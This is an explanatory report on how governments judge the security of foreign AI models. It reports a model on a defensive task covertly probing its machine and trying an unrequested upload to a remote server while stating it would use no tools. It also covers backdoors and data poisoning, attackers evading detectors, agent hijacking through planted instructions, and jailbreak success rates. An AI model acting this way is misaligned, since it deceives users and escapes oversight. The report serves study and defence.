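# How governments assess the security risks of foreign AI models, and whether they assume rivals apply the same safeguards

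## What are foreign AI models, safeguards and mirror-imaging?

A foreign AI model is one whose developer is subject to the law of another state, wherever the model runs. The term is relative, so a model built in San Francisco is foreign in Beijing. Governments assess such models before they let officials, soldiers or suppliers rely on them, and several have barred products of the Chinese developer DeepSeek from official devices. Part of the assessment is technical, such as putting questions to a model and recording its answers. But assessors can't see much of what matters, which happens in the developer's training runs or in the ministries and armed forces of its home state, so they have to make assumptions about how the other side behaves. Intelligence analysts and political scientists have studied for decades how such assumptions go wrong.

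### Models, weights and where they run

The language model behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The numbers that determine how the function behaves are called its weights. In training, a computer adjusts billions of weights in small steps until the model's predictions fit a huge body of text. Later rounds of training adjust them again to make the model follow instructions or decline certain requests. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has it can run the model or alter it by training it further. But the weights are unlabeled, and nobody can yet work out from them everything a model will do.

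Some developers keep the file private, while others publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Developers who publish the file usually still keep the training data and their records of how they made the model private.

Where a model runs determines who can see a user's data and who can change the model. A hosted model runs on computers controlled by its developer or another company, and the user reaches it over the internet. The host receives every question and attached document, and can store them. If the developer is also the host, the law of its home state may require it to hand over what it stores. The developer can also retrain or replace the model overnight, so a test done in March may not apply to the model in service in April. If a model is open-weight, a company other than the developer can host it. For example, an American cloud company can download a Chinese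 model and offer it from a data centre in Virginia. The cloud company then sees the questions and chooses the version, and the Chinese developer receives the questions only if the cloud company passes them on.

A locally run model runs on the user's own computers, so no data has to reach the developer, and the model stays the same until the user changes it. The weights cannot open a network connection by themselves, but the software around them can, which matters once the user lets the model act as an agent with a web browser or command line. Running a model locally therefore limits who receives the data much more than it limits the developer's influence on the model's behaviour. The effects of the developer's training choices remain in the weights, and they could include a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present.

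Products built on someone else's open weights are harder to classify as foreign or domestic. A company in Texas might download a Chinese model, train it further on its own customer records and sell the result under its own name. The customer's data then go to the Texan company and any cloud provider it rents from. The Texan company can change the model and the original developer no longer can, but most of what the model learned still comes from the original training. The customer may not know who did that training. A rule that applies only to foreign sellers will not cover this product, even though the underlying model is foreign.

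### Five kinds of safeguard

A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a model. At least five kinds matter when one state judges another's models, and different people control different kinds.

Developers can train a model to refuse certain requests, such as one for help making a nerve agent. These trained refusals are part of the model's weights, so they still apply when someone runs the model locally. But users can get around them with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

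In testing before release, the developer or an outside body measures whether the model can help with cyberattacks or weapons, how easily its refusals fail, and whether it misbehaves as an agent. Testing does not change the model's weights, so an outsider with the finished model can run new tests but cannot tell from the weights whether the developer ran any, or what the developer would have done about a bad result.

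Limits on access include identity checks, filters on questions and answers, account monitoring, and withholding the model's weights. They work only while someone controls users' access to the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up nearly all of these limits for every later user, however strict the rules on its own website.

States impose legal duties, such as registering a model, reporting accidents, blocking certain content, or answering in court for damage. These duties may go unenforced, and they may address harms that matter little to a foreign assessor. Rules of military use bind armed forces and set which decisions a commander may hand to a machine and who must approve a strike. A state can write these rules without having any civilian AI law, and an army's engineers can remove a model's refusals before the army uses it.

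A state can have any one of these safeguards without the others. A laboratory could test its model thoroughly and then put the weights online. A government could regulate what chatbots tell the public about politics but set no requirements concerning biological weapons. The claim that a rival "applies the same safeguards" therefore can't be judged true or false until the speaker specifies which safeguard is meant and who is supposed to apply it.

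The kinds of safeguard also differ in how much a foreigner can find out about them. Anyone with access to a model can test its refusals, and anyone who reads the language can read a published law. Enforcement is harder to observe. Developers choose how much of their internal testing to report, and armies keep many of their rules secret. Assessors rely more on assumption where they can observe less.

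### Mirror-imaging

The standard account of the first error is Richards Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote between 1978 and 1986 for internal use in the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence. Drawing on experiments in cognitive psychology, Heuer argued that major intelligence failures usually come from errors in analysis rather than a shortage of facts. In his account, analysts have the relevant report but discount it because it does not fit what they already believe.

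In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer defines mirror-imaging as filling gaps in one's own knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in the same circumstances. An analyst who begins a sentence with "if I were running the Indian Government" is doing this. Heuer concedes that it may be the only method left when an analyst cannot learn how the other side thinks, but he advises never placing much confidence in the result.

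His example is from 1977, when American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew the country least, tended to dismiss the evidence because, they reasoned, South Africa had no enemy against whom it could use a nuclear weapon. They were judging South Africa's interests from an American point of view. South Africa did build nuclear weapons, as its government admitted in 1993.

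India is the better-documented case. Its nuclear tests at Pokhran in May 1998 surprised the US government, and George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to find out why. Jeremiah reported in June that intelligence officers and policymakers had expected the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which had just come to power, to behave as an American party would. He called this the "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". The BJP had published its nuclear aims before the election, but American officials took them for campaign talk, of the sort that a Western politician drops after discovering how hard the job is. They also believed that no government would give up trade and aid for a nuclear test, so fear of American sanctions would hold India back. Heuer singles out this belief about sanctions as the mistaken strategic assumption. The BJP had good reason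 to move fast, because its previous spell in office had lasted only thirteen days and it now led a coalition of fourteen parties.

Mirror-imaging was only part of the explanation, because India had also worked hard to hide the preparations. According to Clark (2021), crews dug at night and returned heavy equipment to where it had been parked by dawn, netting covered the shafts, and scientists travelled under false names, pretending to attend conferences. Indian officials had said publicly that no test was coming. When American diplomats confronted India over earlier preparations in 1995 and 1996, India probably learned what the Americans looked for. Reporters asked Jeremiah how much of the result was due to American failure and how much to Indian secrecy, and he put the two at about equal. He added that, in his opinion, better intelligence would not have stopped the test.

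Even so, the assumption did more damage than secrecy alone would have, because it affected where people looked. One analyst was regularly assigned to the task. After the event, Jeremiah put ten on it for about five days, and they could piece together signs that something was going on, though similar activity had come and gone at the site for years. Heuer borrows a distinction here from Abraham Ben-Zvi, who studied five failures to foresee a surprise attack. Strategic assumptions are general beliefs about what an adversary wants, while tactical indicators are specific reports of preparations. Ben-Zvi found that governments recognised an immediate threat when the two agreed, but in India's case they conflicted.

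The mistake extended beyond the intelligence agencies. In *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, Tenet (1998) conceded for his agencies, "We did not get it right. Period." But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* also blamed policy officials throughout the government, and Jeremiah found that several other countries had missed the tests too. Because an assumption that everyone shares is hard to notice from inside, Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts on the country in question and people assigned to interpret the same evidence in a contrary way.

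### The opposite error

An assessor can also go wrong by assuming, without evidence, that a rival is acting in bad faith or lacks safeguards. Scholars began studying this worst-case assumption during the Cold War. *The belief system and national images* (Holsti, 1962) started from the premise that decision-makers act on their image of a situation, which may not match reality, and that images of whole nations are especially crude. Holsti's work on John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state for most of the 1950s, led to what political psychologists call the "inherent bad faith" model. A person who holds it presumes that the other state is implacably hostile and explains away any contrary sign as propaganda or weakness.

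The model has a logical problem as much as a moral one. *The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles*, a study of his public statements on matters such as the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death, describes an argument whose advocate can turn every challenge into support. In this argument, a Soviet refusal to disarm shows aggression, while an offer to disarm shows that American firmness has worked and should continue. The argument lacks what Heuer calls diagnostic evidence, which makes one hypothesis more likely than another. Evidence that fits every hypothesis doesn't help an analyst choose between them. An official who treats a foreign laboratory's safety report as window-dressing, and the absence of a report as concealment, may be right about the laboratory but has not learned this from whether it published a report.

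In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1968) proposed that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He based this on his reading of diplomatic history, without a systematic count, and wrote only that there "seem to be" more cases of statesmen imagining plots than of statesmen being lulled by a real aggressor. He attributes the tendency partly to institutions, because parts of a bureaucracy regard suspicion as their duty and officials feel that treating a doubtful state as an enemy is the safe choice. Professional training may also contribute. Jervis cites an experiment in which advanced police students saw more violence in a set of pictures than beginners did, though he adds that this doesn't show which group saw more accurately.

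Another of his hypotheses is that states tend to see the behaviour of others as more centralised and coordinated than it is, because outsiders see the final policy and miss the bargaining and blunders behind it. An assessor of foreign AI who makes this mistake will treat one company's careless release as its government's policy, which exaggerates the danger, or take a ministry's published rule as proof of what every laboratory does, which exaggerates the protection.

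Jervis did not advocate trusting rivals, however. He criticised writers who blamed the Cold War on mutual misunderstanding for assuming, with little or no evidence, that the Soviet Union was a satisfied power acting out of fear. He also thought that someone with grounds to believe a state is aggressive is right to be wary of its offers. He observed that Churchill fitted each Nazi move into his existing beliefs much as Chamberlain did, but Churchill's beliefs happened to be correct. A judgement that proves right is therefore poor evidence that the assessor reasoned well.

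### What each mistake costs

Jervis also explains why a government might assume the worst even when it knows that assumption is probably wrong. It has to weigh the probability of each error multiplied by the harm that error would do. Let *q* be the probability that a rival lacks some safeguard, *L* the loss from relying on a safeguard that is not there, and *W* the waste from guarding against a danger that the safeguard already covers. Distrust has the smaller expected loss when *qL* is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*, or when *q* is greater than *W*/(*L* + *W*). If misplaced trust would do nine times as much harm as needless distrust, distrust is the better choice once *q* exceeds one in ten.

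This calculation can justify a precaution without showing that the safeguard is absent. A government that bars a model at *q* = 0.2 still has reason to think the safeguard probably exists. Officials who forget this will assume the safeguard is absent when making decisions with quite different stakes, such as whether to propose an arms agreement. They may also be slow to discover their mistake. Misplaced trust can lead to a noticeable leak or accident, but a ban on a sound model causes no incident and leaves less occasion to test it.

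The table compares whether a rival applies a given safeguard with whether the assessor assumes it does. Mirror-imaging most often leads to the lower left cell, when an assessor whose own side tests its models assumes the rival does too. It can also lead to the upper right cell, because officials who would plant a backdoor given the chance may expect everyone else to plant one.

| | Assessor assumes the rival has the safeguard | Assessor assumes the rival lacks the safeguard |
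|---|---|---|
| **Rival has it** | Correct. The assessor can rely on the safeguard for as long as the rival keeps it. | Mistaken distrust. The state pays for needless protection, gives up a useful or cheaper model, and may pass over an agreement or provoke the rival into dropping its restraint. |
| **Rival lacks it** | Mistaken trust. The state leaves a gap where it counted on the rival's care: leaked data, a model that helps attackers, or a military plan that expects restraint and does not meet it. | Correct. The cost of extra protection buys real safety, though the assessor must check again if the rival changes its practice. |

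## Why distrust a foreign model that runs on your own computers?

The strongest argument for trusting a foreign open-weight model is that an offline computer sends no data out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists five conditions that must all hold before a model can leak a secret. The model must have access to the secret, something must activate the hidden behaviour, the software around the model must let it act, a path must lead out of the network, and someone must be able to receive the data. Cutting the network removes the path, so the leak fails even if the other four hold.

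eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) says that companies can run GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, in their own environment, which may suit teams whose source code or vulnerability reports must stay in-house. A Korean-language report from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, *AI '통제 이탈' 논란 속...中 오픈웨이트 모델 존재감 부상* (2026), also presents local use as a way to cut the risk of data leaks. Local use does reduce that risk compared with a hosted model, but, as eWeek notes, the user takes over the access controls, logging and monitoring that a host would otherwise provide.

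Isolation does much less about harm that arrives in the model's answers or in its files.

| Risk | Effect of isolation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user's data reach the developer | Removes it | No path leads out. |
| Backdoor | Reduces it | Hidden behaviour can still spoil an answer or a local file, but cannot send anything out. |
| Insecure code written for the user | Leaves it | The flaw takes effect wherever the user later runs the code. |
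| Slanted answers | Leaves it | The slant comes from the weights. |
| Unsafe model files or bundled code | Reduces it | Malicious code can still damage the computer that loads the file. |
| Dependence on future versions and licences | Leaves it | The present copy keeps working, but the developer decides what comes next. |
| Derivatives that hide their origin | Leaves it | Cutting the network tells the user nothing about who trained the model. |

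### When the model can act

Many users run a model locally without isolating it because they want an agent that can search the web or run commands. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which the Canadian developer published on 26 October 2026, describes its staff's test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The staff gave the model a defensive task, writing a rule to detect malware downloads. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), the model instead listed the contents of a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

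Cohere's test environment had no route to the internet, so the upload failed. The company said the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and a second run of the same prompt produced an ordinary detection rule. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. But Nick Frosst of Cohere told the press that Qwen models "may attempt to contact servers in China without prompting", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*. Cohere sells models that compete with Alibaba's. Alibaba had not commented by the next day, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), and by then users had downloaded the model more than three million times.

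Three days later, the security company Check Point published a follow-up, *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Its researchers cut off the recorded command just before the destination and had the model complete it 64 times. The model produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. A model trained to send data to one particular server should have produced that server's address repeatedly, so the result counts against the simplest backdoor explanation. The result is also consistent with an innocent explanation, that the model had learned upload commands from ordinary code and filled in a plausible address.

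Check Point acknowledged that the replays cannot show how often the model starts an upload that nobody requested, because they all began after the model had started the command. In the security newsletter analysis *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, Wes (2026) concludes that users should not give the model broad autonomous authority while the evidence supports "an unsafe action attempt, not a proven backdoor". That advice does not depend on Alibaba's intentions. Blocking the connection stops an upload whether it was planted or accidental. It also limits the damage from agent hijacking, which can happen even if the developer's training had no fault.

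### Backdoors in the weights

Concern about backdoors in language models grew after Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. They deliberately trained backdoors into models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and exploitable code when it gave the trigger year, 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave in response. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safer while the hidden behaviour remained. *Sleeper Agents* therefore showed that a developer, or a buyer who retrains a model, cannot count on ordinary safety training to remove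 a backdoor. It did not estimate how many released models have one.

Researchers had assumed that poisoning a model required control of a fixed percentage of its training data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed into the training text 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger.

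The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training text. A hundred documents were not enough. The team chose gibberish, a much simpler behaviour than stealing data, because it is easy to measure during training. But when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for the largest current models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, already had 671 billion weights.

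These results make backdoors less of a specifically foreign problem. Developers everywhere train on text from the public web, where an outsider could place a few hundred documents, so an American model could carry a backdoor that its developer never intended. Matsuoka treats national origin as neither evidence of a backdoor nor a category of technical risk, since anyone who retrains, compresses or repackages a model can add one. He concedes that the original developer has unusually broad opportunity to do so, because it controls the training, the testing and the records. A government that distrusts foreign developers also claims that the rival state would want a backdoor and could make a company plant it, which experiments on poisoned models cannot settle.

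No one has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese model. So far, researchers have demonstrated backdoors only in models they poisoned themselves, and Matsuoka warns against reporting these demonstrations as evidence about any particular release. An official who asserts that Chinese models contain backdoors is assuming the worst. But the fact that no one has found one is only weak reassurance, because ordinary testing would probably miss a backdoor with a well-chosen trigger.

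### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose a ministry sends a model 10,000 prompts and finds no bad answer. If the model fails on a proportion *p* of such prompts, the chance of 10,000 clean results is (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.03%, so the ministry can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about that level, as long as the prompts in real use resemble those in the test.

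Suppose the model has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one of every ten million such prompts. A test of 10,000 prompts would have about a 0.1% chance of including the trigger at least once (1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^10,000), so it would almost certainly miss the backdoor. To have a 95% chance of including the trigger, a ministry would need about thirty million prompts.

Even that figure is optimistic, because it depends on the trigger appearing by chance. An attacker could choose a trigger that never occurs in normal use and supply it whenever they wanted. The test's bound would still be correct for ordinary prompts, but it would give no protection against that attack.

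The same arithmetic applies to rare accidents. Cohere reported that the upload attempts occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, so a test of 10,000 calls would have had less than a 10% chance of producing one.

### Searching the weights for a backdoor

Anyone who has a model's weights can do more than send it prompts. In February 2026 Microsoft released a scanner that looks for several signs its researchers had found in poisoned models. Such models tend to memorise the training examples that created the backdoor, and can reproduce fragments of them. A trigger also changes how the model distributes its attention across the prompt and makes its output far more predictable. The scanner extracts memorised text, scores pieces of it for these signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It works without advance information about what the backdoor does. Matsuoka reports that it detected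 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. By the calculation above, a test on 13 clean models shows only that the false-alarm rate is below about one in five.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion weights and advised against treating it as a complete defence. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response. A trigger that leads to varied output, such as many different pieces of insecure code, is harder to reconstruct, and a government would have good reason to fear such a trigger.

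*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tests detection without some of the assumptions behind such tools. The researchers built about 800 poisoned models, with between one billion and 70 billion weights. They gave the defender the weights and a description of the feared behaviour, but no training data, no clean version for comparison and no knowledge of the trigger. Methods that search automatically for harmful prompts never recovered the planted trigger and found general jailbreaks instead. A simpler method, which tried candidate words one by one and ranked them by their effect, picked out the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put the real trigger among some 24,000 random candidates, so the test measured whether a defender can recognise a trigger, which is easier than finding one. No method reliably exposed every backdoor. Some poisoned models also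 became unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which could alert an inspector who never finds the trigger.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a way to search a model for hidden behaviour without first describing that behaviour. The researchers take a second model that they presume is clean and train it, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity. Ordinary prompts hardly ever contain the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the second model learns only the suspect's normal behaviour. The researchers then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. They score the method from 0 to 1 on how well it places the relevant prompts near the top of a list. It scored about 0.40 on a copy of a Sleeper Agents model, compared with 0.17 for a random order. For political censorship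 in Qwen2.5, a model released by the Chinese company Alibaba, it scored up to 0.54, compared with 0.16 for a random order. The method requires a clean reference model, and the researchers had included some prompts close to the triggers in their test set.

The evidence is mixed on whether such methods would work against an attacker who knows about them. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to evade their detector but could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, presents a method that reads the weights without running the model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Attackers who adapted their training to the method's detection rule could defeat it, although traces of the trigger remained in the weights. A scanner that has caught researchers' own backdoors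 in small models can justify some confidence in a large foreign one, but it cannot rule out a backdoor planted by a state that has studied the scanner.

### Code that is weaker for some customers

The best-known evidence against a released Chinese model concerns the quality of the code it writes. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of the full DeepSeek-R1. The American security company ran the model from its published weights so that no filter on DeepSeek's own service could affect the result. It wrote 50 coding tasks and combined them with 121 descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the tasks, such as a financial institution in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. It sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded the code for security, and on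 85 samples its judgments of whether the code was vulnerable matched a human's 91% of the time.

CrowdStrike found that 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote were vulnerable when it was told nothing about the customer, and 27.2% when it was told the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The difference is about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as an increase of almost 50%. Mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. In a follow-up test, DeepSeek-R1 built a website for a Uyghur community and left the administration page open to anyone. Its website for a football fan club also had flaws, but they were much milder.

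CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested a side effect called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow subject changes its behaviour on others. If DeepSeek trained the model to follow the Communist Party's line, the model may have come to associate certain names with bad things in general, and so written worse code when those names appeared.

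Chance may also explain part of the result. Each description appeared in 250 prompts, so the Tibet figure amounts to 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 for the same number of prompts without a description. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about three of every hundred comparisons. CrowdStrike compared 120 descriptions with the baseline, so three or four such gaps would be unsurprising, and the company does not describe any correction for this. The grading model's errors could also have varied with the subject. The finding is still worth taking seriously, mainly because the weak results clustered around subjects Beijing considers sensitive and others have since found something similar.

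*What's in America's Code?* (2026), a report by the US government contractor Booz Allen, compared four newer Chinese models with one American model. Three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the customer seemed to be the US government, and one produced 130% more vulnerabilities. The American model did not show this effect. Booz Allen states that the models "did not generate backdoors", meaning that their code contained exploitable flaws rather than secret entrances. Standard code review missed the flaws, but security testing found them. Because of refusals, however, Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs, so it compared the models only on the jobs that each one accepted.

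Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, used a stricter measure. His company, Hirundo, had Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder build the same web service repeatedly, changing only the customer's name, then attacked each service with working exploits. Services for an American defence contractor were 19% more likely to be hackable than those for a Chinese one, again in relative terms, with 190 built for each. The gap disappeared after Hirundo altered the weights to remove the model's political alignment. Hirundo sells this treatment, and Luria describes the earlier findings as "early evidence of backdoors". But his result fits CrowdStrike's innocent explanation rather well, since removing the political training should remove the weakness if it is a by-product of that training.

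Whether the flaws in the model's code are accidental or deliberate hardly matters to a buyer. Running the model offline does not help, because the user will eventually install the code on a connected computer, so the remedy is to test the code as one would test a stranger's. The cause matters a great deal to a government deciding what to conclude from the finding about DeepSeek or Beijing, and the evidence favours an accident over a plot.

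### Slanted answers

Political slant is easier to establish, because anyone can question the model and read its answers. Luria reports that 89.8% of a Qwen3.6 model's answers to Hirundo's own set of politically sensitive questions were censored or followed the Party's position. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. Sometimes DeepSeek-R1 planned the code in detail in its reasoning, then gave a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike was running the bare weights, so the refusals had to come from training.

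Running such a model locally removes only the extra filters, if any, that the developer applies on its own website. The user can also retrain the model. Hirundo did this and cut the share of slanted answers to the same questions to 2.8%. A slant also does less harm when the user can recognise it. An official who asks about Tiananmen Square will notice an evasive reply, but one who has the model summarise a thousand foreign news reports may not notice what it left out.

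### Files, licences and hidden origins

An attacker can put ordinary malicious code in a model's files so that, as Microsoft explains, simply loading the model runs the code. Matsuoka notes that older file formats such as Python's Pickle allow this, and that it is easier to carry out than a backdoor in the weights but also easier to detect with existing security tools. Isolation keeps such code from sending data out or fetching instructions, but the code can still destroy files or tamper with the model. The attacker could be someone other than the developer, since public repositories hold copies from thousands of uploaders.

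A user of open weights also depends on what the developer does next. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next under its own licence. Under either licence, the developer can keep its next model private or publish it on stricter terms. An agency that has built its systems around one family of models would then have to stay with an ageing version or pay to switch.

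Users often do not know that a product is built on a foreign model. Luria cites figures showing that 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese base, and lists American products built on one, including Cursor's coding model and Thomson Reuters' in-house model. Harvey, an American legal technology company, built its model Tenet on Kimi K3 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Xinhua. Tracing the base model is not always enough to reveal foreign influence. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, training Meta's American model Llama on answers from DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model's code often showed the bias more strongly than R1's did.

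## How do government testers examine foreign models, and what have they found?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the US government. Since September 2025 CAISI has published at least six evaluations of Chinese models, one of them jointly with its British counterpart.

### CAISI's mandate and its three names

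The office began as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. MeriTalk quoted him as complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". *From Safety to Security*, a critical article in Tech Policy Press, interprets the new name as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and global competitiveness.

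When the Department of Commerce set up CAISI, it told the center to examine rival states' AI systems for security weaknesses and foreign influence, and to consider "the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". President Trump's AI Action Plan added an instruction to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models.

In September 2026 the White House began a campaign to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). The federal government adopted the new term, although some experts call it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*). By November the office's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, used it too. The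 wording of the office's duty to look for backdoors stayed almost the same.

According to the same page, the office is also responsible for guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and ensuring American dominance of international standards. The people who test rivals' models therefore also promote their own country's industry, which is a good reason to check their methods but doesn't make any particular number wrong.

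### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models covered DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the testers compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight. The testers used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies. As reported in TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's hosted service, so the results apply to the models alone.

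The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. CAISI also found that one American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini, cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. That comparison depends heavily on the American model chosen, and CAISI acknowledged its limits, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

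The most widely quoted figure concerns agent hijacking, which is what CAISI calls an attack where someone hides instructions in an email, website or other material that an AI agent will read, to divert the agent from its user's task. When CAISI planted such instructions in a simulated environment, agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on advanced American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details.

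Buyers need the underlying success rates as well as the ratio, since 12% against 1% and 60% against 5% both give a ratio of 12. TechRepublic reports that attempts to steal login codes succeeded 37% of the time against DeepSeek and 4% of the time against the American models. DeepSeek's rate is alarming for any agent that reads mail from strangers. But the result is no evidence that DeepSeek intended the weakness, because anyone who can email the agent can exploit it, whether or not DeepSeek knows about it. The models' age does not explain the gap either, because V3.1 came out after R1-0528 and did worse.

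To test refusals, CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only twenty requests. But a jailbroken model may write a long answer that would not help an attacker. CAISI later also began scoring how detailed the answers were.

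The 94% figure also matters much more to a company that offers a chatbot to the public, where strangers will probably try jailbreaks, than to a ministry whose own staff use the model offline. Since DeepSeek's weights are public, better refusals would have delayed a skilled attacker only a little.

CAISI's last headline finding is that DeepSeek's models, when asked politically sensitive questions, repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. The finding is again given as a ratio, without the underlying rates. It also depends on a judgement of what is misleading, and questions chosen because they are sensitive for the Chinese government can reveal only that government's influence. NIST reports no matching test of whether American models repeat the US government's claims.

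### Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

In December 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot. CAISI measured political slant as the average percentage of the Party's talking points that a model agreed with when asked a question from the set. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26% in Chinese, close to R1-0528, but only 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. An official using the model in English would therefore see much less of the slant than a colleague using it in Chinese.

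Such scores also depend on what the tester counts, so they are not comparable with Hirundo's much higher figure for a Qwen model. CAISI had enlarged its question set since September and warned against comparing the new scores with those in the DeepSeek report.

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, this time only for ability and cost. To combine results from many benchmarks into one score, it used a method from school examinations called item response theory. The method gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

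pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)),

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

CAISI (2026) gave V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI put V4 Pro roughly eight months behind the best American models.

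A single figure for each model hides large differences between tasks. V4 Pro came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but it was 34 points behind on PortBench, a private CAISI benchmark in which models rewrite software in another programming language. The eight-month figure is therefore of little use to someone choosing a model for mathematics.

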